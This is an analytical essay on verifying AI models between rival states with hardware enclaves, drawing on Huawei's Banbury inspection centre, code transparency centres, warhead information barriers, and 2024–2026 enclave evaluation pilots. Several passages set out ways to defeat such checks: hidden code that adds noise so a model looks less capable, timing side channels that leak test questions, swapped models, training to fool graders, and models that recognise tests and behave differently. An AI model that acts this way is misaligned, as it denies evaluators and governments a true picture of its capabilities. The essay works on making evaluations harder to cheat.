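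The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei's British subsidiary owned it, and Huawei funded all of it. The staff were Huawei employees, although all 22 of them in January 2013 were British. They needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they received it, which typically took six months. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) records that three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave.

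The parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and recommended that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, employ the staff instead. GCHQ replied that Huawei employees could use the company's internal database of defects, which outsiders almost never see, and could push its engineers in China to improve. The committee pointed out that better engineering would not protect Britain from flaws planted on purpose.

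The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, sided with GCHQ, partly because Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have complicated access for anyone the company did not employ. But the review agreed that GCHQ should lead the appointment of senior staff and that the centre needed a formal oversight board.

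The board began work in 2014. The head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. Civil servants, network operators and HCSEC's director also had seats. Under the terms of reference in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), members were to seek consensus, but GCHQ had the final decision. Huawei could accept this because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. States A and B would find it much harder to agree on who had the final decision, since that state could overrule the other about its own technology.

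Each year the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence, at the British government's expense and with security-cleared staff. They checked whether Huawei's headquarters could influence the centre through its budget, hiring, purchasing, work programme or reports. They did not assess the quality of the technical work or who could get into the building and its computers.

The auditors found only minor lapses. In 2019 the centre gave Huawei three reports on low-impact problems before formally disclosing them to the NCSC or the operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). The following year, Huawei delivered six of nine pieces of hardware late. The letter giving the centre's director authority over money and staff expired in December 2020, and Huawei was slow to replace it. The board also complained that a contractual matter had limited the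 NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. It still concluded that the centre was independent, which seems fair. But an owner could use late deliveries and expired letters to obstruct inspectors without openly refusing them.

### Proving that the inspected code is the installed code

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary that the machine runs. The Banbury staff mostly needed to read source code, but British networks ran binaries, so a dishonest company could show inspectors clean source code and install a binary that didn't match it.

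Inspectors can check the binary in a network by compiling the source code independently and comparing the two files. These can differ even when the source is the same, because the tools or their settings may vary. The NCSC therefore asked for binary equivalence, which allowed the centre's version to differ from Huawei's as long as someone could explain every difference.

The centre first tried this in 2011 but failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the source code. Huawei also did not begin releasing the platform code, the software underlying its individual products, until March 2012, well after the centre opened. In December 2016 the company promised to provide everything, and it finished redelivering the code about a year later.

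The centre could not reliably reproduce Huawei's binaries even with the full code. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report described a disorderly build process. The virtual machines Huawei used to compile its software contained leftovers from earlier work. Some tools did not give the same result every time, and components with the same version number could differ significantly. Huawei had rejected many of these findings when the centre first reported them in 2016.

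| Year of work | Product evaluations completed | Progress on binary equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One product could be built repeatedly from source |
| 2018 | 39 | Operators could not use that version; checks on other pilot products were unfinished |
| 2019 | 42 | The centre verified eight product builds |
| 2020 | 24 | Huawei met the requirement for eight builds |

The eight builds verified in 2019, after eight years of trying, gave the NCSC confidence that the centre had inspected those products as installed. But Huawei had achieved this through a special project for Britain rather than its normal software development, and the NCSC doubted that the improvement would last. The centre's workload also kept growing. In 2019 it had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. Huawei said they all came from a global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence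 of this and so could not rely on inspections in other countries.

In a model test, the weights would be easier to check than the inference code, because they are a fixed file that both sides can fingerprint without compiling anything. The inference code is ordinary software, and the staff of A and B would want to read its source code, but attestation covers only the binary. Unless both can compile that source and get the same fingerprint, they could approve one program and attest another. They should require repeatable builds from the start, because Huawei's experience suggests that adding them to an old and complicated product takes years.

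### Why the board gave only "limited assurance"

In July 2018 the board told the National Security Adviser that it could give only limited assurance that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks from Huawei's equipment. The two main reasons were that the centre could not trace the code it had inspected to the binaries in the networks, and that many products relied on another company's software that would lose its normal support in 2020, before some of the products reached the end of their lives.

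The next report was harsher, finding "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. One example concerned OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypting communications. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, the centre found 70 complete copies of four different OpenSSL releases, and 304 partial copies. A later version had only six complete copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known weaknesses, some dating from 2006.

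The staff also looked at how the base station copied data in memory. Unsafe copying functions can write past the space set aside for the data, which may let an attacker take control. Huawei's own rules required safe versions, yet about 11% of the direct calls to one family of functions used unsafe ones. In some places programmers had redefined a function with "safe" in its name to call the unsafe version, so a reviewer who checked only the names would have missed the problem.

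One of the most useful checks took place in June 2018, when the board met at Huawei's site in Shanghai, where company engineers could run searches on the live development systems. Huawei first presented its official process for managing software components. The NCSC then chose OpenSSL and asked for specific searches, which showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of versions of it, some of them unsupported. The inspectors learned more by choosing the example themselves than they could have from the presentation. The institute in state B would likewise gain from choosing some questions or experiments after the company could no longer change the model.

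Huawei promised to spend 2 billion dollars over five years on better engineering, but in 2019 the board called this an initial budget for activities that the company had not yet specified. Some repairs went well, and by the start of 2021 Huawei and the operators had dealt with all but a quarter of the circuit boards with the outdated operating system. But the quality of new software had not improved overall.

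The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) responded to the 2019 report by announcing that its equipment had no backdoors, meaning deliberately hidden ways in. The board had only attributed the defects it found to poor engineering, which does not prove that there were no backdoors. GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee years earlier that nobody could read more than a million lines of code and be sure of having found everything. Planted flaws are even harder to identify in careless code, because they can look like ordinary mistakes.

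The same limit applies to white-box tests of a model. The institute might find worrying behaviour but be unable to tell whether the company trained it in deliberately. If it found none, it would have even less basis for a conclusion than the Banbury staff, because nobody can yet read weights the way a programmer reads source code.

The NCSC reasonably argued that finding so many problems meant the inspection was working. In 2018 alone, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. The NCSC could offer even limited assurance only because the centre understood the defects fairly well. An inspection can therefore be useful to a suspicious state even if it doesn't establish that the technology is safe.

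### What decided Huawei's place in British networks

The critical reports did not lead to Huawei's exclusion. In January 2020, after two years of limited assurance, the British government decided to let the company supply up to 35% of the less sensitive outer part of new networks, as Tech Monitor (2020) reported. It reversed that decision on 14 July, announcing that operators could not buy new Huawei equipment for 5G networks after 31 December 2020 and had to remove what they already had by the end of 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

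In between, on 15 May, the United States had tightened its export rules to restrict the supply of chips to Huawei if the company had helped design them and the manufacturer used certain American technology, even in a factory abroad. The NCSC explained in its published analysis that the change affected the Banbury centre in two ways.

The centre belonged to a company under American sanctions, so Huawei seemed unable to send it the affected equipment, designs or binaries. The NCSC concluded that this stopped the centre from doing its job, and agreed with Huawei to move it into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, on 1 November 2020. Huawei still owned the new company indirectly, but the company was not on the American sanctions list.

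The second difficulty had no such remedy. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or develop new chips with new and untested tools. The centre would have to examine those tools as well, and the NCSC did not think it could hire enough specialists. It warned that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely hard and perhaps impossible.

The NCSC made an exception for the equipment that connects homes to fibre networks. Nokia and Huawei were the only major suppliers, and relying on one company seemed riskier than using Huawei for a short transitional period. The UK Government's *Draft Designated Vendor Direction* likewise exempted fibre access equipment from its ban on equipment that Huawei had altered because of the American rule.

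A third country had thus disabled an inspection that both the inspectors and the inspected company wanted to continue. States A and B would run the same risk if their enclave depended on chips from state C. Even if they agreed on every detail, state C could forbid the manufacturer to supply replacements, fix a security flaw or confirm that a chip was genuine. A stock of spare parts would help only with replacements.

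Little is publicly known about the centre's later work. Huawei had promised binary equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020, but outsiders cannot check whether it kept the promise. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had published none of the board's annual reports since 2021. According to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, the technology department later said the oversight committee's work had ended and "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it.

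### Reading rooms for source code

Microsoft has let governments inspect the source code of Windows and other products since 2003, and Russia and China were among the first to sign up. It later opened "transparency centres" in places including Redmond, Brussels, Singapore and Beijing, where officials can read and test the code but cannot take it away. The centres work like a statistics office's safe room, except that the visitors are checking whether the owner has hidden something from them.

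Kaspersky opened its first transparency centre in Zurich in 2018, a year after the US government ordered federal agencies to remove its antivirus software. Visitors could review the source code and compile it to compare the result with the product on sale, a form of binary equivalence. The US Commerce Department still banned sales of Kaspersky's software in the United States in 2024, arguing that the Russian government could direct the company and that only a ban would remove the risk. Kaspersky replied that the decision was based on politics and theoretical concerns instead of an examination of its products.

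Both positions make some sense. A code review can show what a program currently does, but antivirus software receives frequent updates and has deep access to the computer it protects. The United States was concerned about what Russia might later order Kaspersky to do. An institute that tests a model in an enclave faces the same limit, because the company could change the model afterward.

American critics also worried when Russia was the inspector. Russia required some foreign companies to submit security software for review before selling it to parts of the Russian state. In 2017 Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a contractor for a Russian defence agency examine ArcSight, a program the Pentagon used to detect intruders. The company said it had supervised the review at its own site outside Russia and that no code had left. Former American officials and security experts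 objected that a reviewer could still find a flaw, remember it and use it. The security company Symantec stopped allowing such reviews, and in 2018 Congress passed a law requiring Pentagon suppliers to disclose them.

Banbury carried the same risk in the other direction. Huawei was selling equipment in 140 countries by 2013, and its centre reported weaknesses to an arm of a British intelligence agency. The centre normally told Huawei at the same time so that the company could repair them. In rare cases, as it did once in 2019, it delayed sending Huawei the full details so that Britain could protect itself first. This was a sensible precaution, but other countries using the same equipment had to trust Britain not to exploit the delay.

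The company in state A would face this risk whenever the institute found a way around the model's safeguards, because state B's intelligence service could use that method on the public version. Even if the institute had to report such discoveries, nobody could tell whether it had reported all of them.

### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Suppose a state has promised to dismantle a nuclear warhead, and foreign inspectors want to know whether a container really holds one. Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons, which a detector beside the container can measure, but a full measurement would also reveal secrets about the weapon. If the inspectors come from a country without nuclear weapons, the host also has a legal reason to hide these secrets, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others build such weapons.

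An information barrier is a device between the detector and the inspectors that keeps the inspectors from seeing the measurement. Its computer receives the full measurement, compares it with limits that both sides have agreed on, and turns on a green or a red light. For example, the light might turn green only if the container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium, with less than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239, as is typical of weapons material.

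From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked through the Trilateral Initiative on a way for the IAEA to check plutonium from dismantled weapons while it was still in secret shapes. American scientists demonstrated a working system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000. A Russian laboratory in Sarov built another and demonstrated it to Americans in 2009. The partners also drafted much of a legal agreement, but it never came into force, and the IAEA did not begin regular inspections of this kind.

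Britain and Norway started their own project in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they exchanged roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and Britons playing the inspectors. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so no real secrets were at risk. The teams practised following it through dismantling and used an information barrier they had designed together. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, dealt with letting inspectors into a sensitive site under escort.

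Both projects had to assure the host that the device would not leak secrets, for instance by storing the measurement or sending it out by radio, and assure the inspectors that it was not rigged to show green whatever was in the container. Whichever side handles the device last could tamper with it, so each side wants to be the last to check it. The inspectors cannot take it apart afterwards, because it may still hold some of the secret information.

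Designing the device together helps, and so does choosing at random. Suppose that the host supplies ten identical devices. The inspectors pick one for the measurement and take five others home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one device, there is a 10% chance that it is the one used and a 50% chance that the inspectors find it in their laboratory. Rigging more devices does not help. With three rigged, the chance that the inspectors use one of them and take home only honest ones is

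3/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 = 1/20,

or 5%. The host can take some of the remaining devices to check for leaks. All this assumes that an expert who takes a device apart will recognise any tampering, which is why designers of information barriers prefer simple electronics.

The two sides can also test the device on something that is not secret. The Sarov instrument had an open mode, which displayed full measurements of ordinary reference material, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights. If the lights agree with the open measurements, the inspectors have some reason to trust the lights, though a device could still be rigged to detect the real inspection and show a false result.

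### Where a model differs from a warhead

States A and B could use several of these methods. They could design the test program together and buy a large batch of chips from which each side picks some at random to examine. They could first test a public model whose score both already know, which would help them find ordinary errors. They would also have to agree in advance what happens to the machine afterwards. They have one advantage over warhead inspectors here, because both sides have put secrets into the machine and both might want its storage destroyed.

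The chips are much harder to check than an information barrier. A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and an expert who took one apart could easily miss a small change. If every chip had the same hidden flaw from the factory, choosing chips at random would not help.

Warhead inspectors also had little to hide from the host, because both sides knew what the device would measure and where the limits were. The Banbury staff worked for Huawei and routinely told it what they had found. These arrangements therefore offer almost no experience of protecting the inspector's secrets, as the institute must do with its 2,000 questions.

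The two governments would also find it harder to agree on a limit for a model. Physicists can say what ratio of plutonium isotopes is typical of a weapon, but the governments have no comparable measurement to establish that a model answering 1,200 biology questions correctly is dangerous while one answering 1,100 is not.

In a warhead inspection, the host could put the wrong object in the container, so inspectors use seals and cameras to track the warhead from the missile to the dismantling hall. An AI model with evaluation awareness, unlike plutonium, can recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. The institute could therefore get a misleading score even if an honest company ran the right model on an untampered machine.

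## Trials of hardware enclaves for AI evaluation

Since 2024 a few organisations have tried to protect both sides' secrets by putting a model and a confidential test into the same hardware enclave, whereas statistics offices and warhead inspectors mostly had one side's secrets to protect. OpenMined ran the first trial, using public material. In 2026 Google let two outside evaluators test one of its proprietary models this way, and a think tank measured how much an enclave slows down a test that reads a model's internals.

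### How each side checks the machine

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI says some customers have been reluctant to move sensitive work to the cloud because cloud operators can read what is in memory. Enclaves encrypt that memory, but encryption does not protect the data if the software inside the enclave copies it out. So the institute in state B and the company in state A both need to know exactly what software is running before they send anything.

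Trask and colleagues describe an operating system with no keyboard, mouse or screen and with remote login switched off. Otherwise, an administrator could log in after the check and change the program. Engineers also remove or restrict the applications' ability to send messages out.

When the machine starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next one before handing over control. The firmware measures the core of the operating system, which measures the programs that start after it, and so on up to the application that runs the test. The fingerprint is a hash, a short number computed from a file so that changing a single character gives a completely different result. A common method folds each new hash into a running total:

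new total = hash(old total, hash of the next layer)

A change in one layer changes every total after it, and no later program can restore the original value. The chip puts these measurements into the attestation report and signs it.

From a hash alone, the institute can learn only that the machine is running some fixed piece of software. To find out which, it needs the source code and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file and so the same hash. This is stricter than the binary equivalence that Huawei took years to achieve. It also saves work, because the institute can leave the compiling to an organisation it trusts. A single honest outsider who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. State A could report a false mismatch to delay a test, but anyone else could repeat the build and refute the claim.

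The institute then asks the enclave for a report. A dishonest host could save a report made while the machine ran the right software and present it after changing the software. To prevent this, the institute sends a new random number and accepts only a report that contains it. The host could also pass on a genuine report from one machine while directing the institute's questions to another. The enclave therefore creates a new pair of encryption keys when it starts and puts the public one in its report. The institute uses that key to set up its connection, so no other machine can read what it sends.

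The company makes the same checks separately, so neither side relies on the other's verdict. Both still have to trust the chip maker for the lowest layer of software, which is closed and which outsiders cannot rebuild. Trask and colleagues argue that a targeted attack through this layer would be hard, because it is the same for every customer and the operator cannot alter it for one victim. Users can also reject chips whose firmware is older than a version they choose. These protections are a good answer to a company that worries about its cloud provider, but they would reassure state B less if the chip maker were in state A, because an intelligence service that got a flaw into firmware used everywhere could also get into the institute's enclave.

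### From mock model to shutdown

In the test between A and B, the procedure that Trask and colleagues propose would work like this:

1. The company prepares its weights and inference code, the institute prepares its 2,000 questions and grading code, and they agree to go ahead.
2. One of them rents a machine and starts the enclave.
3. Each side asks for an attestation report and checks it.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its secret material for the other to practise on.
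5. Each side uploads its real material and its code, blacking out any secret parts of the code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they chose beforehand.
8. The enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key.

A mock has the same form as the real material but invented contents, like OpenSAFELY's dummy data. For example, the institute could supply multiple-choice questions about cooking so that the company's engineers can check that their code reads the file correctly. The form can still reveal something about the real material. If every mock question carries one of ten topic labels, the company learns the topics unless the institute disguises them. When a model uses a standard interface, the company can name that interface instead of providing a mock.

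Shutting down the enclave partly solves the problem of deleting secrets from a machine in a rival country. The enclave encrypts files on disk with keys that exist only in its protected memory, so the files become unreadable when the shutdown erases those keys. If state A cut off access halfway through a test, the institute would lose its results but leave no readable questions behind.

In this procedure, the real weights and questions go onto the machine before the two sides have approved each other's code, whereas in the 2024 pilot they went on only after approval. Rivals should prefer the pilot's order, because if they disagreed about the code, no secrets would be on the machine yet.

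### Approving code that the other side may not read

OpenMined's program syft-restrict enforces the rule that blacked-out code may call only approved functions. When either side submits its code, the program examines the hidden lines and certifies that they follow the rule. The list of approved functions would exclude any that open a network connection or write to a place from which another program could send data out. The institute then knows that the company's hidden lines do arithmetic and cannot themselves transmit the institute's questions, although it does not know what they calculate.

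This is possible because developers can write inference code almost entirely as calls to public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, and the secret part is how they combine those calls.

Both sides still have to agree on the list. A function that saves a file may be harmless on one machine and dangerous on another, where a maintenance program regularly sends saved files to the host.

The list also doesn't ensure that the hidden code gives a fair result. The company's hidden lines could detect questions about pathogens and add random noise to the model's internal values, using only arithmetic functions on the approved list. This would make the model look less knowledgeable than it is. Friendly evaluators may reasonably ignore this possibility, but the institute could not. It would have to insist on reading any code that can change the model's answers, which is most of the code the company would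 want to hide.

### The 2024 pilot

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined, the UK AISI and Anthropic first tried such a procedure. The test used GPT-2 and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers.

Anthropic and the AISI each kept their material on their own servers. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU to support enclaves. GPUs are the chips that do most of the computing for AI. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and data, then submitted it with rules on its inputs, its outputs and how it could run. Services run by NVIDIA and Microsoft checked the attestation. Once both organisations approved the code, the enclave fetched the model and questions, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. A shared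 log let both organisations review what had happened.

Writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. Beers and Toner describe the run more roughly, as taking under two hours. Setting up the servers and opening the organisations' firewalls was done separately.

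The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, and Anthropic could read the AISI's evaluation code, both of which a real test would need to hide. Participants also found the process exposed them to too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock a web browser shows next to a secure address.

A and B could not expect to finish checking the code in half an hour. The people on the call had no reason to suspect each other's code, and nobody had anything to gain by hiding a trap in it. Engineers from rival states would have to look for deliberate traps, which is closer to the work that took years at Banbury. They should also be wary of a padlock, because relying on it would mean accepting someone else's judgement about which details matter. The pilot's choice of host suits rivals better. Microsoft owned neither the model nor the questions, so neither side had to put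 its secrets on the other's machine.

### The 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google announced the first test of this kind in which both sides had real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) said in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the Gemini model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The participants call it "frontier class", which overstates how advanced it was. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and it had been generally available since July 2025. Its weights were secret, but losing them would have hurt Google much less than losing those of a new leading model.

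Two evaluators took part. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. AVERI chose them from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AISI then ran its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

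AVERI's test ran in Google's cloud on a machine with an Intel processor and one 80-gigabyte H100. Google streamed the weights into the enclave, where its usual model server ran them. That server exchanged data with the other software over a channel internal to the machine.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of their design. Some of Google's own functions remained in Gemini's inference code because rewriting it to use only public library functions would have been too much work. AVERI could not inspect all of these functions or restrict them to an approved list, and it knowingly accepted that it had to trust Google not to have included anything that copied the prompts.

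The checks on the operating system were also incomplete. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders validate the build process. But each build takes a private signing key as an input, so nobody else can compile the source and get the same file. AVERI could confirm that the machine was running the version Google had published, but not that this version was built from the published source.

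Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI relied on Google to confirm that the enclave was genuine, even though it was trying to hide its prompts from Google.

These weaknesses matter more in combination because, in this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, wrote the code that AVERI could not inspect, built the operating system and vouched for the result. Google might have been able to cheat without colluding with the chip makers, Intel and NVIDIA. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google DeepMind "was unable to see" the prompts and responses. That is a fair description if Google followed the agreed procedure, but the technical report does not support it if Google set out to cheat.

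The participants were not very independent of each other either. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and its lead author lists both Google and OpenMined. Google was also an early funder of PySyft, the OpenMined software that ran the test. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment for its work. AVERI does, however, accept credits to use models from Google DeepMind and other developers.

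Even so, the prompts were much less likely to end up in training data by accident than if AVERI had sent them through Google's ordinary interface, and accidents are the main risk when organisations have a good relationship.

Most of the fixes A and B would need are clear. A host in a third country could run the machine, and the institute's own engineers could check the attestation against the chip makers' certificates without going through the company. An operating system with reproducible builds would remove another dependence on the company. Rewriting the inference code would be harder. Google judged it too much work even for the cheapest model in an older family. The two sides might instead disconnect the machine from every network after loading it, run the test while both watched the cables, and carry the result out on a drive. This would make it much harder for the uninspected code to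 send the questions anywhere, though it could still hide some of them in the result.

### Answers without a published score

AVERI decrypted the model's answers, and its own staff judged them. It gave Google a confidential report with observations and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research. The partners published no score for Gemini and did not say how many prompts they used. For comparison, MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes more than 24,000 prompts per language, half of them private.

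Interpreting even a perfect result requires knowing the number of prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 50 prompts, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With no failures on 12,000 prompts, the limit would be 0.025%. Without the number of prompts, outsiders can learn from the pilot that the procedure works, but nothing about how safe the model is.

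Without scores, they also cannot compare the test with one run outside an enclave. *Attestable Audits* (2025) offers a little more evidence from a prototype on Amazon's cloud, reporting that standard tests gave the expected results inside the prototype's enclaves. It also proposes that the enclave sign each result and send it to a public registry, where users of the model could check it. States A and B could use a private registry instead, so that neither could later deny a score.

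Google could let AVERI read every answer because it trusted AVERI. The company in state A could not trust a rival with the transcripts in the same way, but the answers could be graded inside the enclave instead. This seems feasible for AILuminate, because MLCommons normally uses a group of specially tuned AI models to judge answers. *Auditor in a box*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, similarly runs an openly available language model inside an enclave. Both A and B could examine such a grader beforehand and check its fingerprint during the test.

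If the grader were open, the company could also run it on its own computers and train its model to write dangerous answers that the grader mistakes for harmless ones. The institute could reduce this risk by choosing one of several approved graders at random on the day of the test. It would still lose the chance, which AVERI had, for a person to notice something odd that no grading rule covered.

*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* argues that the same process problems arise whether an evaluator is auditing a friendly lab or two distrustful states are checking each other. Both cases do need agreed code, a trustworthy machine and limited results, but friendly parties can skip a step that proves too burdensome, as AVERI did when it accepted code it had not inspected.

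### Is the tested model the deployed one?

Even a perfect enclave would not by itself show state B that the model the company brought is the same one it offers to the public or uses internally.

Basic attestation covers the software that loads as the machine starts. If the weights arrive afterwards, the enclave must also compute their hash and add it to the signed report. Sun and Choi's *ManaTEE* describes a system, begun at TikTok, that does this. The system's report contains hashes of the model and the test script, along with a fresh random number, which ties a result to one set of weights and one test.

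A model's behavior depends on more than its weights. Developers usually add standing instructions to a user's question, and an instruction to give short, cautious answers could lower the score on a biology test even if the weights stayed the same. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system for public agencies in which an outside verifier can also check the scoring rules, the prompt template and the input format. The institute would need to check at least these, plus any filters the company places around its public model.

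Trask and colleagues do not publish a hash of Gemini's weights or describe any comparison between the model in the enclave and the one Google's customers use. AVERI could have made a rough check by sending harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public service. Similar answers would have ruled out a completely different model, but not one that Google had altered only in its answers about weapons. Exact matches would also be hard to get if the two copies ran on different chips, because tiny rounding differences can lead a model to choose different words. Beers and Toner had mentioned that later versions of OpenMined's system could protect against swapped models.

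The institute can keep a hash from the test, but somebody then has to check the computers that serve the public against it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced AI, discusses this as "deployment integrity", meaning assurance that software is running unaltered on a chip. One way to get that assurance would be to run the public service in enclaves too. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for designing such a service, including how the weights get into it. Anthropic's purpose is to protect users' data and the model, but the same machines could give inspectors a hash of the weights they are running.

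The institute would not have to check every machine. Suppose that 1% of the company's servers ran a different model and the institute picked 300 servers at random. The chance of finding at least one of them would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95,

or 95%. This assumes that the institute has a complete list of servers and that the company cannot change the software between the choice and the check.

A rival would be least likely to get a complete list of machines. Attestation can identify the program on a known machine but cannot reveal that another machine exists. The company could submit an ordinary model for testing, run it faithfully on all its public servers and keep a more dangerous one at a site unknown to the institute. An enclave could therefore support an agreement about models on sale much more easily than one about every model a state possesses.

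Innocent changes also break the match between hashes, for example when a company rounds a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. The two states would have to decide whether a rounded model needs a new test, and the company would want the answer before building its service.

Other methods could supplement attestation. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) recaps a meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without open access to their weights. One method was recomputation, in which a checker reruns some past requests to see whether the agreed model gives the same answers. This would still require a trusted place to run the weights. Another was the zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. Such proofs require less trust in hardware, but for large models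 they take far more computing than generating the answers.

### Larger models and deeper tests

Both pilots' accounts put the slowdown from a GPU enclave at under 5%, but neither team measured it. The figure in the 2026 report comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article about the H100. It probably holds for simple tests. Trask and colleagues say that people spend much more effort on legal agreements and code review. Enclaves without a GPU are far more expensive. Running the prototype in *Attestable Audits* cost 2.2 times as much as doing the same work on an ordinary processor, and 21.7 times as much as on a GPU.

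A leading model would not fit on the machine that Google used. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the weights alone fill 1,000 gigabytes, and

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5,

so the test would need at least 13 H100s. Each chip would have to prove that it was genuine, and the chips would have to encrypt the data they exchange. Trask and colleagues name a test across many connected machines as their next milestone.

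The think tank Pour Demain has run GLM-5.1, a large model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave on eight NVIDIA H200s. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) published the results in June in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work at Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used. Anyone can download GLM-5.1's weights, so the trial tested speed and feasibility without putting a secret model at risk.

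Pour Demain wanted to read GLM-5.1's activations, as a white-box evaluator would. The enclave slowed the model by 6.7% in normal use, but the slowdown was 33.4% when the evaluators' software copied out activations.

Reading a model's activations inside an enclave adds delays because of how a GPU gets its instructions. An ordinary processor sends them, and a model needs hundreds for every token, the word or piece of a word that it produces at each step. To save time, the usual software records the sequence once and lets the GPU replay it in response to a single instruction. The tool that reads activations has to run a small piece of code after each layer of the model, and a replay would skip that code, so the tool turns the recording off and the processor sends every instruction separately. An enclave encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPU, so each extra instruction adds a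 delay, even though the GPU itself works at nearly full speed.

McCann-Sayles and Verma separated these effects in another set of timings:

| How the model ran | Without an enclave | In an enclave | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off, no activations read | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording off, activations read | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

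Reading activations in the enclave took almost five times as long as ordinary use outside it (2.168 ÷ 0.445 ≈ 4.9). Most of the slowdown came from switching off the recording, which made the model about 3.5 times slower even without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest leaving the recording on for layers that the evaluator is not reading, but they had not tried this. The figures come from a company that sells the product, though they show a larger slowdown than the usual 5%.

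Two governments could tolerate white-box experiments taking a third longer, but the slowdown would matter more if the institute had little time. With one week of access, it could run about three-quarters as many experiments as it could without the enclave (1 ÷ 1.334 ≈ 0.75).

Approving the experiments would probably take longer than running them. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators useful signals from inside a model without exposing its weights, and controls on what they may take out. The company could then approve a set of measurements once instead of reviewing new code for every experiment. This would suit A and B for routine checks, such as running a known detector for evaluation awareness. If the institute saw something unexpected and wanted a measurement outside the set, it would have to ask the company, and the request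 would reveal what the institute had noticed.

Tests on many chips also create a new way for secrets to leak. In their account of the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information about a model, even if nobody can read the messages. A hostile developer could also use timing to leak data deliberately, by hiding code that uses only approved arithmetic but does slightly more of it to signal a 1 than a 0. At ten signals a second, this code could send one of the institute's 500-byte questions (4,000 bits) in less than seven minutes to anyone watching the machine's activity. The two sides could make every step take the same time and keep traffic between the chips constant, but this would slow the test further, and neither pilot tried it.

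## Laboratory attacks on hardware enclaves

The 2024 pilot ran on an AMD processor and the 2026 pilot on an Intel one, each paired with an Nvidia GPU. Since September 2025, university researchers have repeatedly broken both makers' enclaves. Many of the attacks also let an attacker forge an attestation report, which the company in state A and the institute in state B would check before uploading their secrets.

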